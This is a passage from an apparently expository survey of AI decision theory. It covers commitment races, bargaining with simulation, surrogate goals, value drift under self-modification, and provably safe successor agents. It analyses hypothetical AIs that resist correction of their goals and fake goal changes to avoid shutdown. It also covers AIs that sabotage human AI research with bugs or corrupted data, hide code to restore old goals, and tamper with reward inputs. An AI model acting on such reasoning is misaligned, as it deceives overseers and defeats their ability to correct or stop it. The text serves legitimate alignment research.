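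Both agents would benefit from learning more before they commit. But each does better by committing before the other, so they both commit too early. Switching to UDT amounts to making a great many commitments at once, based on whatever the agent believes at the time. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned about the idea, and was later glad that the resolution wasn't really binding, but an AI could make such a resolution binding by editing its own code.

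Even commitments that sound reasonable can do harm. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think about game theory for a while and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely, but they define bullying differently. The first uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. The second thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Suppose they have $100 to divide, and the second AI has no use for more than $50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI $66.67 and the second $33.33, two thirds of the most each could use. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. If the first AI insists on $66.67 and the second on $50, each sees the other as a bully, and they end up in a war that neither can call off.

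Kokotajlo argues that AIs might threaten each other with ruin even though people seldom do, because AIs could make commitments that are far more devastating and more credible. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against, and a reputation for giving in matters less to an agent that doesn't expect to meet many other powerful agents. Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem, but thought they might matter more than giving AIs the right values.

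### Whether capable agents would race

Yudkowsky thinks only foolish agents get drawn into commitment races. Suppose he and another player are dividing $10, and he considers $5 each fair. If the other player demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing otherwise, he will agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5, so the other player gains nothing by making it, however early they committed to it. For a demand of $9, the probability would be just under 5/9. In the dispute over $100, the second AI would agree to the first one's demand about three times in four, leaving a one-in-four chance of no deal, which is much better than a war.

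Others in the discussion replied that the demander might not respond to these incentives. It may have committed itself early in the hope that others would give way, in which case it will keep demanding $6 even when this gains it nothing. It could also punish anyone with a different idea of fairness, to push them towards its own. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he didn't know how to solve. Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory.

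Kokotajlo expects truly rational agents to handle these situations well, but is less confident about the AIs that people will build. An early AI might care only about consequences because its builders gave it CDT or standard game theory, or because this approach works well when no other agents are around. By the time it can rewrite itself into something wiser, it may already be in a race.

The April 2025 online post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that there is no hurry, because an agent only has to commit before it looks at the other side's commitment, and it can usually put off looking for as long as it likes. Two such commitments may still clash, so the post suggests a way to limit the damage. Each side demands a share of a pie and destroys whatever the other takes beyond the remainder. It also destroys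 half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51 per cent, each ends up with 47 per cent. The losses grow quickly with larger demands, since two sides that both demand d per cent each get 200 − 3d per cent. If both demand 60 per cent, each gets 20 per cent.

Within a week, the author found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, to give in to any opponent that bound itself without knowing about the exception. The exception can't encourage anyone to make demands, because it doesn't apply to opponents who know about it, so adding it seems harmless. But if agents add it, opponents that committed without knowing about it will win after all.

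### When prediction weakens a bargainer

An agent can also lose a negotiation because it knows too much. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game that Vladimir Slepnev published in 2011. A human and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars. Otherwise neither gets anything. The AI uses UDT and can simulate the human perfectly. The human can't simulate the AI, but knows that it is a powerful predictor and will choose the best reply:

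| Human writes | AI's best reply | Human gets | AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 7 | 3 | $7 | $3 |
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |
| 10 | any number | $10 if the AI writes 0, otherwise nothing | nothing |

The human therefore writes 9, and the AI foresees this and writes 1. (Writing 10 would be risky, because the AI would get nothing whatever it did and would have no reason to choose 0.)

Once the human has decided to write 9, foreseeing this helps the AI, because it gets $1, while an AI that guessed 5 would get nothing. But the AI's ability to predict has already hurt it, because the human writes 9 only in the belief that the AI will foresee this and write 1. Two players who can't predict each other might well both write 5, in which case the ability to predict costs the AI $4.

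This can happen even if the AI is an imperfect predictor. Suppose the human is sure to get $5 by writing 5, but gets $9 by writing 9 only if the AI predicts it, which happens with probability p. Writing 9 is better if 9p is more than 5, so p must be above about 0.56. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online discussion of Slepnev's game, covers a smaller version in which the numbers may add up to at most 3. In that version, the human should make the larger demand if the AI's accuracy is above 50 per cent.

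One participant in that discussion asked why the AI doesn't rewrite itself to always write 9. This would work if the human found out before choosing a number. But if the human has only heard that the AI predicts well, both will write 9 and get nothing. An AI that always wrote 5 would have the same problem.

Wei Dai's example of a subtle mistake has the same structure. Before bargaining with another agent, an AI might simulate that agent at length to find out what it will accept. If the other agent expects this, it has an incentive to commit to accepting only a deal that favours itself. The AI will discover the commitment and may see no better option than to agree. It could make this mistake just by being thorough, without realizing that its research was part of the negotiation.

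A more capable agent can do worse even though it could always choose to compute less. That choice helps only if the other side believes the agent has made it, and someone who can't inspect the AI has no way to check. The result still seems odd, and Yudkowsky has treated regret about having more computing power as a sign that something is wrong with a decision theory.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, studied when such an ability helps. In their games, one player can pay to simulate the other and then makes the best reply to what it learns. In one game, the potential simulator picks a row and the other player picks a column. The simulator's payoff comes first in each cell:

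| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player should choose Left, which gives it a higher payoff whichever row the other player picks. The row player therefore chooses Down, getting 2 while the column player gets 1. Now suppose the row player always simulates the column player, with no deduction from its payoff for doing so. The column player can choose Right, knowing that the row player will see this and answer with Up. The row player's payoff then falls from 2 to 1, and the column player's rises from 1 to 2.

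In other games, simulation is an advantage. Kovařík and colleagues proved that it benefits only the simulator in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but in their trust game it can help both players. Alice wants a company's AI to manage her savings but fears it will steal them. Without a way to check, she will probably walk away. If she can spend $7,000 on testing the AI's code, there is an equilibrium in which she gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) extends this work to players whose random choices a simulator can't predict, and shows that determining whether simulation would help is computationally hard in general. An early AI therefore couldn't protect itself by always learning as much as it can about other players, or by never simulating them.

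### Giving in, and refusing too soon

A CDT agent will pay the blackmailer with the computer virus unless it has already committed itself to refusing. Whether it can recover depends on what the blackmailer wants. People who exploit others usually have to keep them alive and reasonably content to get any work out of them. Wei Dai points out that someone who threatened a superintelligence could instead demand that it build an AI with the threatener's goals and let that AI take over. If the superintelligence gave in even once, it might never get the chance to improve its decision theory.

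A hasty commitment to refuse threats could be just as disastrous. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people on an island, one of whom has a bomb, always carries out threats, and uses them to enslave the other. The other escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats and can't hide this, so there is no point in threatening them. But the bomber forgets this for a moment and threatens to set off the bomb unless given a coconut. The other refuses, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit thought it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore that threat. An AI that binds itself to refuse all threats would take a similar risk with opponents who are forgetful or misinformed.

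### How long the exposure lasts

One commenter, replying to Wei Dai, imagined an AI that others can exploit at first but that will fix this within 100 years. Such an AI would be fine if nobody exploited it before then. The commenter thought people could plausibly build one, and that this would be easier than building an AI with no flaws from the start. But the commenter still wanted builders to try to verify that an AI had no such flaws, since it is unclear how they could otherwise trust it to remove them.

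Even a small annual risk adds up over a century. If the AI has a one-in-1,000 chance of a ruinous loss each year, it has a 9.5 per cent chance of suffering one within 100 years. If it finishes the repair in a year, the risk is only 0.1 per cent.

The online post *Naive Decision Theory* is more optimistic. It proposes building an AI that assumes no other agent in the universe can modify itself. The post predicts that the AI would have one to two million years of "breathing room" before it had to deal with any rivals, which could give it time to grow and work out a better decision theory.

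Slepnev gave two replies. The first was that an AI with this assumption in its code wouldn't believe in rivals even when it saw them. It would keep planting gardens while alien ships circled overhead, and would resist anyone who asked it to build weapons instead. The second was that a rival might act before the AI even exists. Suppose an alien AI predicted a million years ago that people would build an AI of this kind, and committed itself to a mutually destructive war unless the new AI gave up 99 per cent of its resources. When people switch the new AI on, it works out that the alien exists and surrenders immediately. The alien made the commitment only because it foresaw the surrender.

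This scenario is rather far-fetched. The alien would have to predict which decision theory people on another planet would choose. The new AI would have to deduce from its knowledge of physics that this particular alien exists, since otherwise it would have no reason to surrender. But someone nearby with a copy of the AI's original code could do much the same, as in Retro Blackmail, and a faster repair would do little to prevent it.

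The million-year estimate also leaves out rivals on Earth. In the 2018 discussion about CDT, Yudkowsky assumed that someone would build a second, unaligned AI about three months after the first. If so, an AI that needed a century to repair itself would face rivals for nearly all of that time.

### Precautions

Yudkowsky's answer was to give the first AI the limited task of stopping the next one from destroying the world. He thought CDT could plausibly be good enough for this, as long as the AI thought only about things near in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every field, and was not free to modify itself.

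These limits address several of the dangers. An AI that never thinks about distant civilizations can't surrender to one, and an AI that ignores remote possibilities won't pay Pascal's mugger. If it can't rewrite itself, it also can't lock in a bad policy or remove its other limits. But a blackmailer on Earth with a copy of its code could still threaten it. The restricted AI also can't repair its own decision theory, so this plan postpones delegation rather than making it safe. Yudkowsky thought its builders would still need to understand LDT to know which kinds of thinking to restrict.

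Wei Dai would have the AI work on philosophy first. Any decision theory people come up with may have flaws that others can exploit, so Dai thinks it is potentially dangerous to spend a superhuman amount of computation on anything except philosophy until that work gives the AI reason to do something else. An AI that followed this advice would not simulate its rivals before it understood the risks. Kokotajlo similarly suggests that an AI should avoid thinking in detail about what its adversaries might commit to until it has found good bargaining strategies. Both plans need time, which an AI with competitors might not have, and neither stops the competitors from committing themselves while it thinks. Dai's advice also depends on the AI being good at philosophy.

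An updateless agent could also leave room for later learning. Its policy can make its actions depend on what it observes, so it might commit to resisting extortion while leaving open what counts as extortion. But its initial beliefs determine which lessons it can act on under the policy, and it can't plan specifically for a possibility it hasn't thought of. It could add a general rule to do whatever it would have chosen at the start if it had known about the possibility. However, a policy that leaves more room for revision is less likely to deter anyone. Another proposal is to make every commitment provisional for a fixed period, after which each party can confirm or withdraw it in response to what the others decide. This could start new races to confirm first.

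Builders may have good reasons to let AIs commit themselves despite these risks. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu and Subramanian (2025) trained agents that could propose plans and voluntarily commit to them. In tasks where the agents' interests partly conflicted, they learned faster and earned more reward than agents trained by other methods. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that an AI's commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene. Builders who want other agents to trust their AI's promises therefore have a reason to give up some of their ability to correct it.

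*Surrogate goals* can make threats less harmful without first working out the best way to bargain. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI agrees to leave a market. Bob can make his AI care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If the AI refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. This works only if Alice believes that the AI cares about the burned money.

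*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on language models in 101 scenarios. The goal was for the models to respond to threats of burning money exactly as they would to ordinary threats. Simply instructing a model to do this worked much less well than fine-tuning it, which was tested on the old GPT-3.5, or splitting the task into three separate prompts. In the three-prompt method, a model first checks whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money, then translates any such threat into an ordinary one, and finally responds to the translation. The model doesn't see the original threat when it responds, so it can't treat it less seriously. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

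Builders could install a surrogate goal before launch, while the AI's decision theory was still poor. This would reduce the damage when the AI refused a threat and the other side carried it out. But an AI that would have handed over its resources under the original threat would also hand them over under a harmless threat against the surrogate goal.

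## When self-modification preserves goals and when it lets them drift

Any safeguard that builders install before launch, such as a surrogate goal or a utility ceiling, works only as long as the AI keeps it. An AI that rewrites itself many times might lose both its safeguards and its original goals. *Value drift* is a change in an agent's goals, over successive versions, that the first version would not have approved. It differs from the drift in a CDT agent's optimization target, which happens even when the utility function stays the same.

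### Why an agent would protect its goals

The usual reason for expecting goals to survive self-modification comes from Steve Omohundro. An agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now, and by that standard the change nearly always looks bad. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagined a book-loving agent that adopts the goal of burning books at an arsonist's suggestion. Its later self would destroy what it values now, so the agent has a strong reason to guard against such suggestions.

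*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives another example, a robot that values only winning at chess. If someone tries to make it value checkers too, it will resist. Suppose it wins 100 games of chess a day, and after the change it would win 50 games of chess and 50 of checkers. Its present utility function gives no value to wins at checkers, so by that measure the change would halve its achievements.

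Omohundro also expected agents to write their goals down clearly. Builders may bury a goal in a complicated algorithm, and an agent that expects its later versions to rewrite themselves will want those versions to know exactly what to preserve.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved that a self-modifying agent never switches policies under certain assumptions. At every step, the agent chooses both an action and the policy that will make its next choice. It discounts the future at a constant rate, nothing in its environment can read or alter its program, and it switches policies only for a strict improvement. A strictly better policy would have to do better from some later point onwards. But at that point the original policy would already choose the best available combination of action and next policy, so no other policy could beat it.

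Hibbard showed that one of the best policies never modifies itself, but the agent might rate other policies just as highly even though they modify it in harmful ways.

### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, closed this gap and also found agents for which Omohundro's argument fails. At each step in their model, the agent acts in the world and picks the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. The utility function scores every step between 0 and 1, and each further step counts for γ times as much as the one before. If γ is 0.99, a step 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as the present one, and the highest total discounted score the agent can get is 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

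Changing a policy is closely related to changing a utility function, because for any policy there is a utility function that is maximized by following it. A successor that behaves badly is therefore much like a successor with bad goals. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's success by its original utility function, even if the agent later adopts a different one.

Their example is a chess-playing agent that submits its moves as text and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it expects an average reward of 0.6 per step if it keeps playing properly, and 0.1 if it stops choosing its moves carefully. With γ at 0.99, the discounted totals are 60 and 10. Whether it uses the command depends on how it values the future.

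A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. If it uses the command, it will give every later step a perfect score, so it values the change at 100 and makes it. Everitt and colleagues proved that this is always an optimal choice for a hedonistic agent, since no policy can beat a perfect score at every step. Afterwards, the agent has no reason to play good chess. It might be indifferent to being shut down, or it might care only about surviving to keep getting perfect scores, which could make it very hard to stop.

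An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions however it modifies itself. It expects to go on playing good chess after using the command, so it calculates a value of 60 whether or not it uses it. Everitt and colleagues proved that self-modification makes no difference to the value an ignorant agent calculates. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid changes that ruin it, and may damage its own circuits or program by accident. Designers who assume that actions affect only the outside world typically build ignorant agents.

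A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it takes into account that the modified version will choose its later actions. It foresees that this version would play badly, so it values the change at 10 and keeps its utility function.

| Type of agent | Value of playing on | Value of setting utility to 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 | makes the change |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 | may do either |
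| Realistic | 60 | 10 | refuses |

By the main theorem, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The proof uses the fact that choosing a successor is part of the agent's action. If a successor would choose badly after some possible observation, installing it is worse than keeping the original policy, so an agent that acts optimally never installs it. The successor it does install also acts optimally, so the same reasoning applies to the next one.

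The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations. Builders therefore don't have to write a penalty for self-modification into its goals, which would be hard to do without blocking useful changes. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches, so a later policy might contain terrible instructions for situations that never arise.

### What the theorem leaves open

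The theorem protects the utility function but not the information that goes into it. If the chess agent's utility is the reward it receives, a realistic version of the agent won't replace that function, but it might tamper with the chess program so that the program always reports a win. Omohundro discusses a similar robot that maximizes the number in a register of games won, and can increase that number without playing. His solution is to define the goal in terms of what should happen in the world.

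It is also hard to tell which of the three agents a trained system would resemble. *Math for AI safety* (2026) cautions against assuming that an agent trained to maximize a reward will adopt that reward as its utility function. It adds that a theory that predicted an agent's effective goals from its training would be an important advance.

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent begins as a perfect maximizer, that it knows what each modification would do to it, and that its observations don't depend on how it has modified itself. The last assumption fails in Newcomblike problems, where what the agent finds in a box can depend on how it has rewritten itself. The theorem therefore doesn't cover many of the rewrites an agent would make to improve its decision theory.

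Even where the theorem applies, preserving the original goals is good only if those goals are good. If the builders made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, considers this problem worse if the agent learns its values while it works, because its current values then affect what it does and give it many chances to influence what it learns.

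*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert a goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates to it. The paper includes a proof that, under certain conditions, this agent serves the original goal as well as an agent with the unconverted goal would, until an update arrives. The builders would probably have to convert the goal before launch, because an agent with the original goal would see later updates as a loss.

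An agent must be able to learn from corrections as well as accept them. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a conflict between modifications that raise an agent's expected performance and its ability to learn. For example, if an agent keeps enlarging the range of models it can represent, more and more models will fit any given set of corrections. A limited amount of human feedback may then no longer teach it how to behave in new cases.

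### Small mistakes in choosing a successor

No real agent maximizes utility perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps Everitt's model but lets the agent make small errors. The expected utility of each choice, including the choice of a successor, can fall short of the best available by up to ε, counting all later consequences at their discounted value.

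This turns out to allow enormous losses later. Suppose the agent's successors will lose an amount L from step t onwards, measured at step t. Seen from step 1, this loss counts for only γ^(t−1) × L. It fits within the margin as long as that product is no more than ε, so L can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). The agent also can't lose more than the total available, 1/(1 − γ). The worst expected loss at step t is therefore:

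min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit rises as follows:

| Step | Largest expected loss from that step onwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 101 | about 0.027 |
| 459 | about 1 |
| 918 | 100, which is everything |

The agent's behaviour can worsen suddenly instead of steadily. To show that losses can come close to the limit, Tětek and colleagues describe an agent with one action worth 1 and another worth 0. Each version installs the next. With the numbers above, the agent takes the good action for 917 steps and then takes the bad one forever. At step 1, the switch is so distant that the discounted loss is only 0.99^917 × 100, or just under 0.01, so the plan is within the margin. At step 459, the agent has still taken only the good action, but the switch is now close enough that the discounted loss is about 1.

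An agent that could not rewrite itself and always stayed within its margin would avoid this collapse. At step 918, taking the bad action even once would lead to a loss of 1, a hundred times what its margin allows. The self-modifying agent may no longer check that loss against the margin, because it has replaced the program that would have done so.

Greater accuracy helps little. If ε were 100 times smaller, the agent could still lose everything by about step 1,376, only 458 steps later. Heavier discounting makes the problem worse. If γ were 0.9 and ε were 0.01, the agent could lose at most 10, and it could lose all of that by step 67.

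These limits are also averages over everything that might happen, so an unlucky agent can lose much more, and much sooner. Suppose an unusual event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening at step 1. The agent could install a successor that behaves perfectly unless the event happens, but loses everything if it does. Seen from step 1, the expected loss is 0.0001 × 99 = 0.0099, which is within the margin.

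Someone who discounts the future as heavily as the agent has no reason to worry, since the loss, as valued from the start, is never more than 0.01. But designers may have added the discount only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. They would still care about what happens at step 918, and so would anyone alive then.

### Errors that do not grow

Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong goals or beliefs. The most these agents can lose stays the same over time.

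Suppose the agent's utility function is wrong by up to ε = 0.01 at each step. One action is really worth 1 and another 0.98, but the agent values both at 0.99. It may always take the worse one and lose 0.02 per step, or 2 in total when the discount factor γ is 0.99. This equals the general limit, 2ε/(1 − γ). The agent can lose as much looking ahead from step 918 as from step 1. If each error is randomly 0.01 too high or too low, the agent can still lose 0.5 on average, a quarter of the worst case.

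Wrong beliefs can be much more expensive. If the probabilities the agent assigns to its next observation are always within 0.01 of the truth, the limit is:

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) = 200 − 100.5 = 99.5

That upper limit on the loss is nearly all of the available reward, and Tětek and colleagues showed that the true worst case is at least half as large. In their example, one bad observation ends all further rewards. A safe action never leads to it and a risky action leads to it 2 per cent of the time, but the agent believes that both carry a 1 per cent risk. It may therefore take the risky action every time, and can then expect only about a third of the available reward of 100.

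Wrong goals or beliefs can thus cause large losses, but self-modification doesn't increase those losses. An agent with a slightly wrong standard still applies it perfectly when choosing a successor and rejects any successor that does worse by it, so the standard never moves further from the right one. But an agent that chooses imperfectly may accept a successor that is bad even by the agent's own standard, as long as the damage comes late enough.

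This matters for builders who hope that an AI will correct their mistakes. If the AI reasoned perfectly, it would preserve a small error in its initial utility function without making it larger. But if the way it selects successors had even a small weakness, they could lose goals that the builders had specified exactly.

Tětek and colleagues analyzed only the worst case for agents that choose imperfectly, so their result limits what anyone can guarantee but doesn't predict what a typical agent would do. They assumed that the agent can make any modification at any time and that its errors have a fixed upper limit. Random errors, most of them tiny and a few large, might give a different result. They also assumed exponential discounting and no human correction. People who checked the agent every 100 steps and could repair it might prevent the collapse, provided that the agent let them and that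 they could recognize a dangerous successor while it was still behaving perfectly. An agent that knew about its own mistakes might rewrite itself less often, but in this model its reasoning about those mistakes is subject to the same errors.

One proposed remedy is to give the agent metagoals, which are goals about how its goals may change. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) uses a theorem about *contraction mappings*, which are processes that bring any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed proportion at every step. For example, if each rewrite changed the agent's goals at most half as much as the one before, the total change could be no more than twice the first change. The paper also considers letting goals evolve indefinitely at a limited pace. Both approaches require the agent to follow its metagoal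 accurately when it chooses a successor, so an agent that chooses badly might lose the metagoal too.

### Changing goals on purpose

Omohundro allowed for three exceptions to goal preservation. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for having a utility function of zero. An agent short of storage might delete parts of its utility function that it expected never to use. An agent might also add a desire for revenge and reveal it to opponents to deter attacks.

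Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, developed the idea behind the revenge example. They expect an AI to change its goals deliberately if the change would better serve its old utility function, the AI cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function.

In their story, an AI that cares only about making paperclips realizes that its programmers will probably switch it off. Suppose it would make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips if they left it on, but there is only a 10 per cent chance of that, so it expects to make 100 tonnes. If it gave equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, it might make only 500 tonnes, but the chance of being left on would rise to 90 per cent. It would then expect to make 450 tonnes, so it makes the change. It would do even better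 to fool the programmers into thinking it had changed, since 90 per cent of 1,000 tonnes is 900, so they have good reason to want proof that the change is real.

Greater honesty can be a disadvantage. In another of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows it is strong will leave it alone, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who is unsure will raid the surrounding fields. Suppose the AI loses 100 units of utility if the castle is destroyed and 20 if the fields are raided. If everyone knows the AI can't lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so its silence will reveal when the castle is weak, and it will lose 50 on average. If everyone knows it can lie, the attacker learns nothing from what it says and raids the fields, so the AI loses 20 every time.

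These cases don't contradict Everitt's theorem, because the theorem assumes that other agents don't respond to the AI's utility function, and here they do. The paperclip maker also uses the realistic method. It judges the change by its present goals, correctly predicts how its later self will behave, and expects the change to produce more paperclips.

The AI may not have to change its goals to get this benefit. It could adopt a policy of keeping certain promises without changing its utility function, as a CDT agent does when it precommits. An LDT agent might keep a promise without any modification if the other side had predicted its reasoning. Miller and colleagues mention the dispute between decision theories but leave it aside. Every policy has a utility function that matches it, so the choice between changing the policy and changing the goals may depend mainly on which change others can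 check more easily.

They also suggest that an AI might change its utility function to become immune to Pascal's mugging. An AI with unbounded utility would have a reason to do this only for threats that the change would deter, not for offers.

Deliberate changes can add up to value drift even when the agent approves each one. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance. To make it binding, each changes its goals to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally, expecting to get more of its favourite product as a result. They then unexpectedly meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Under their new utility functions, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree, and the former paperclip maximizer now wants to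 rid the universe of paperclips.

The AI could have prevented this by adding a clause to its first change that made it very averse to any later change its original utility function would rank as worse. But such a clause might make it a less attractive ally. A thumbtack maximizer wants to know that its partner will keep valuing thumbtacks, and could be suspicious of any provision that gave the old goal control over later changes. An AI might even hide a virus in its own code to restore its old goals later, so both its allies and its later self would have to look for one.

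Miller and colleagues expect AIs' goals to change most under extreme competition. They imagine many AIs with the same technology that can't coordinate and will die if they fall even slightly behind. If an AI that originally wanted paperclips can gain resources by caring less about them and more about treating its allies well, each AI has to go a little further than its neighbours, until almost nothing remains of its original goals. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would have no need to change. They regard these changes in goals as exceptions to the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The published title, as Häggström (2020) gives it, limits this to the "strong" thesis, which says the claim holds in any environment.

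### Whether an AI would decline to improve itself

An AI that values its current goals might also decide that rewriting itself is too dangerous. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a more capable successor would threaten an AI for the same reasons that advanced AI threatens people. Successors can have almost any goals, most goals give them a reason to seek power and resources, and it is hard to make them share their creator's goals.

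An AI may fail to pass on its goals if it copies the objective its builders used to train it, because training often produces goals that only resemble that objective. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, and the AI learned to collect as many as it could. When keys later outnumbered chests two to one, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

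Salib imagines an AI that learned to value bending metal into paperclips rather than the paperclips themselves. If it trains a successor with the same objective, the successor might discover that casting paperclips is more efficient, and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips but do much less bending, which the first AI would regard as a disaster. The first AI can't simply copy its own goal into the successor, because it doesn't know how its billions of parameters represent that goal.

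An AI could avoid the need for training by making exact copies of itself, but the copies might compete with the original if its goal was to maximize the amount of metal it bends itself, not what its copies bend. Faster hardware is safer, but Salib thinks running much faster could also change an AI's priorities.

Whether an AI stops for these reasons depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognizing the danger, improving itself, and making a successor share its goals. Salib expects them to arrive in that order. To recognize the danger, an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. Improving itself also requires advanced knowledge of machine learning, and passing on its goals is harder still, because most ways of building a more capable system won't preserve them. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off when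 AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

It can be rational for an AI to build a successor even if it recognizes that the successor might not share its goals. Suppose the AI expects to achieve 100 units of utility as it is. By the AI's standard, a successor would achieve 1,000 if it shared the AI's goals and nothing if it didn't. To maximize expected utility, the AI should build the successor if the chance of shared goals is above 10 per cent. If the successor could achieve a million times as much as the AI, any chance above one in a million would be enough.

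A utility ceiling would make the AI more cautious. With the smooth ceiling from the discussion of Pascal's mugging, set at 200, the 100 units would count for about 67 and the 1,000 units for about 167. The AI would need a 40 per cent chance of success to gamble on a successor. Without a ceiling, an AI could understand Salib's argument completely and still take the gamble.

The AI's own future may also be insecure. If there is an even chance that people will replace it with a newer model that achieves nothing by its standard, staying as it is would be worth only 50 units, and a 5 per cent chance of success would be enough to justify building the successor in the first example. Salib accepts that competition could push AIs into improving themselves, but thinks they could cooperate to prevent it, since there might be only a few of them at first and they could show one another their code. They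 might even sabotage human research by adding bugs or corrupting data. But cooperation would require AIs with different goals to trust one another, and each would gain by secretly finding a way to pass on its own goals.

The prediction applies only to AIs that decide for themselves whether to improve. Salib sets aside systems that have no model of their own goals and that people use as tools for AI research. People can also train more capable models without asking the existing ones.

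Salib's argument may be less of an obstacle for an AI with a poor decision theory than for one that wants to become more intelligent. In the Monday example, the CDT agent only added an instruction to take one box and did not change its values. But the example assumes that the agent's decision procedure is in readable code, separate from its goals. If training has spread both across the same billions of parameters, the AI might not be able to change one without risking changes to the other.

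A cautious AI might then keep the decision theory it started with, including flaws it recognized and wanted to repair. An AI that modified itself anyway might not have noticed the danger, or its utility function might have made the gamble worthwhile. Builders who want an AI to recognize the danger and still repair itself would have to give it a way to check a successor before it hands over control.

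## Whether an agent can check that its successor is better

A mathematical proof would be the strictest check. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. This would rule out unproven changes to its decision theory, but the machine would still evaluate every candidate theory by the standard it already had.

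### Rewriting only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* describes a machine that starts with an ordinary problem solver, a list of axioms and a program that searches for proofs. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's entire initial code and its utility function. The proof searcher looks for new code together with a proof that switching to it would raise expected utility. When it finds both, the machine switches to the new code. The new code may replace any part of the old, and Schmidhuber notes in *2006* (2007), an essay on the history and future of AI, that a rewrite may even destroy the proof searcher.

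A machine that accepted the first small improvement it found might get stuck at a local maximum. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem is meant to rule this out for a machine that must prove, before rewriting itself, that switching now is better than continuing to search for other rewrites. According to *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), such a machine can't get stuck in this way.

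If the axioms are true, this test would catch programming errors and successors that pursue different goals. It can't catch a mistake in the utility function or in the axioms' account of what would happen if the machine acted otherwise. If the axioms define the value of a rewrite as CDT does, for example, the machine will install Son-of-CDT and have a valid proof that this was the best choice. Similarly, a machine with an unbounded utility function could prove that adding a bound would be a mistake.

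### The Löbian obstacle

Proof has an advantage over testing when an agent rewrites itself many times. If each rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-million risk of disaster, a million rewrites carry a 63 per cent risk. A valid proof adds no risk at each step as long as its axioms are true. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's post introducing his 2013 paper with Marcello Herreshoff, gives this reason for studying proofs. The paper models agents that approve successors much like themselves, which approve similar successors in turn. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this *tiling*, because the design repeats over time as a tile repeats across a floor.

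The most obvious design for a tiling agent does not work. Suppose a parent agent acts only if its proof system, T, proves that the act is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same T but thinks faster.

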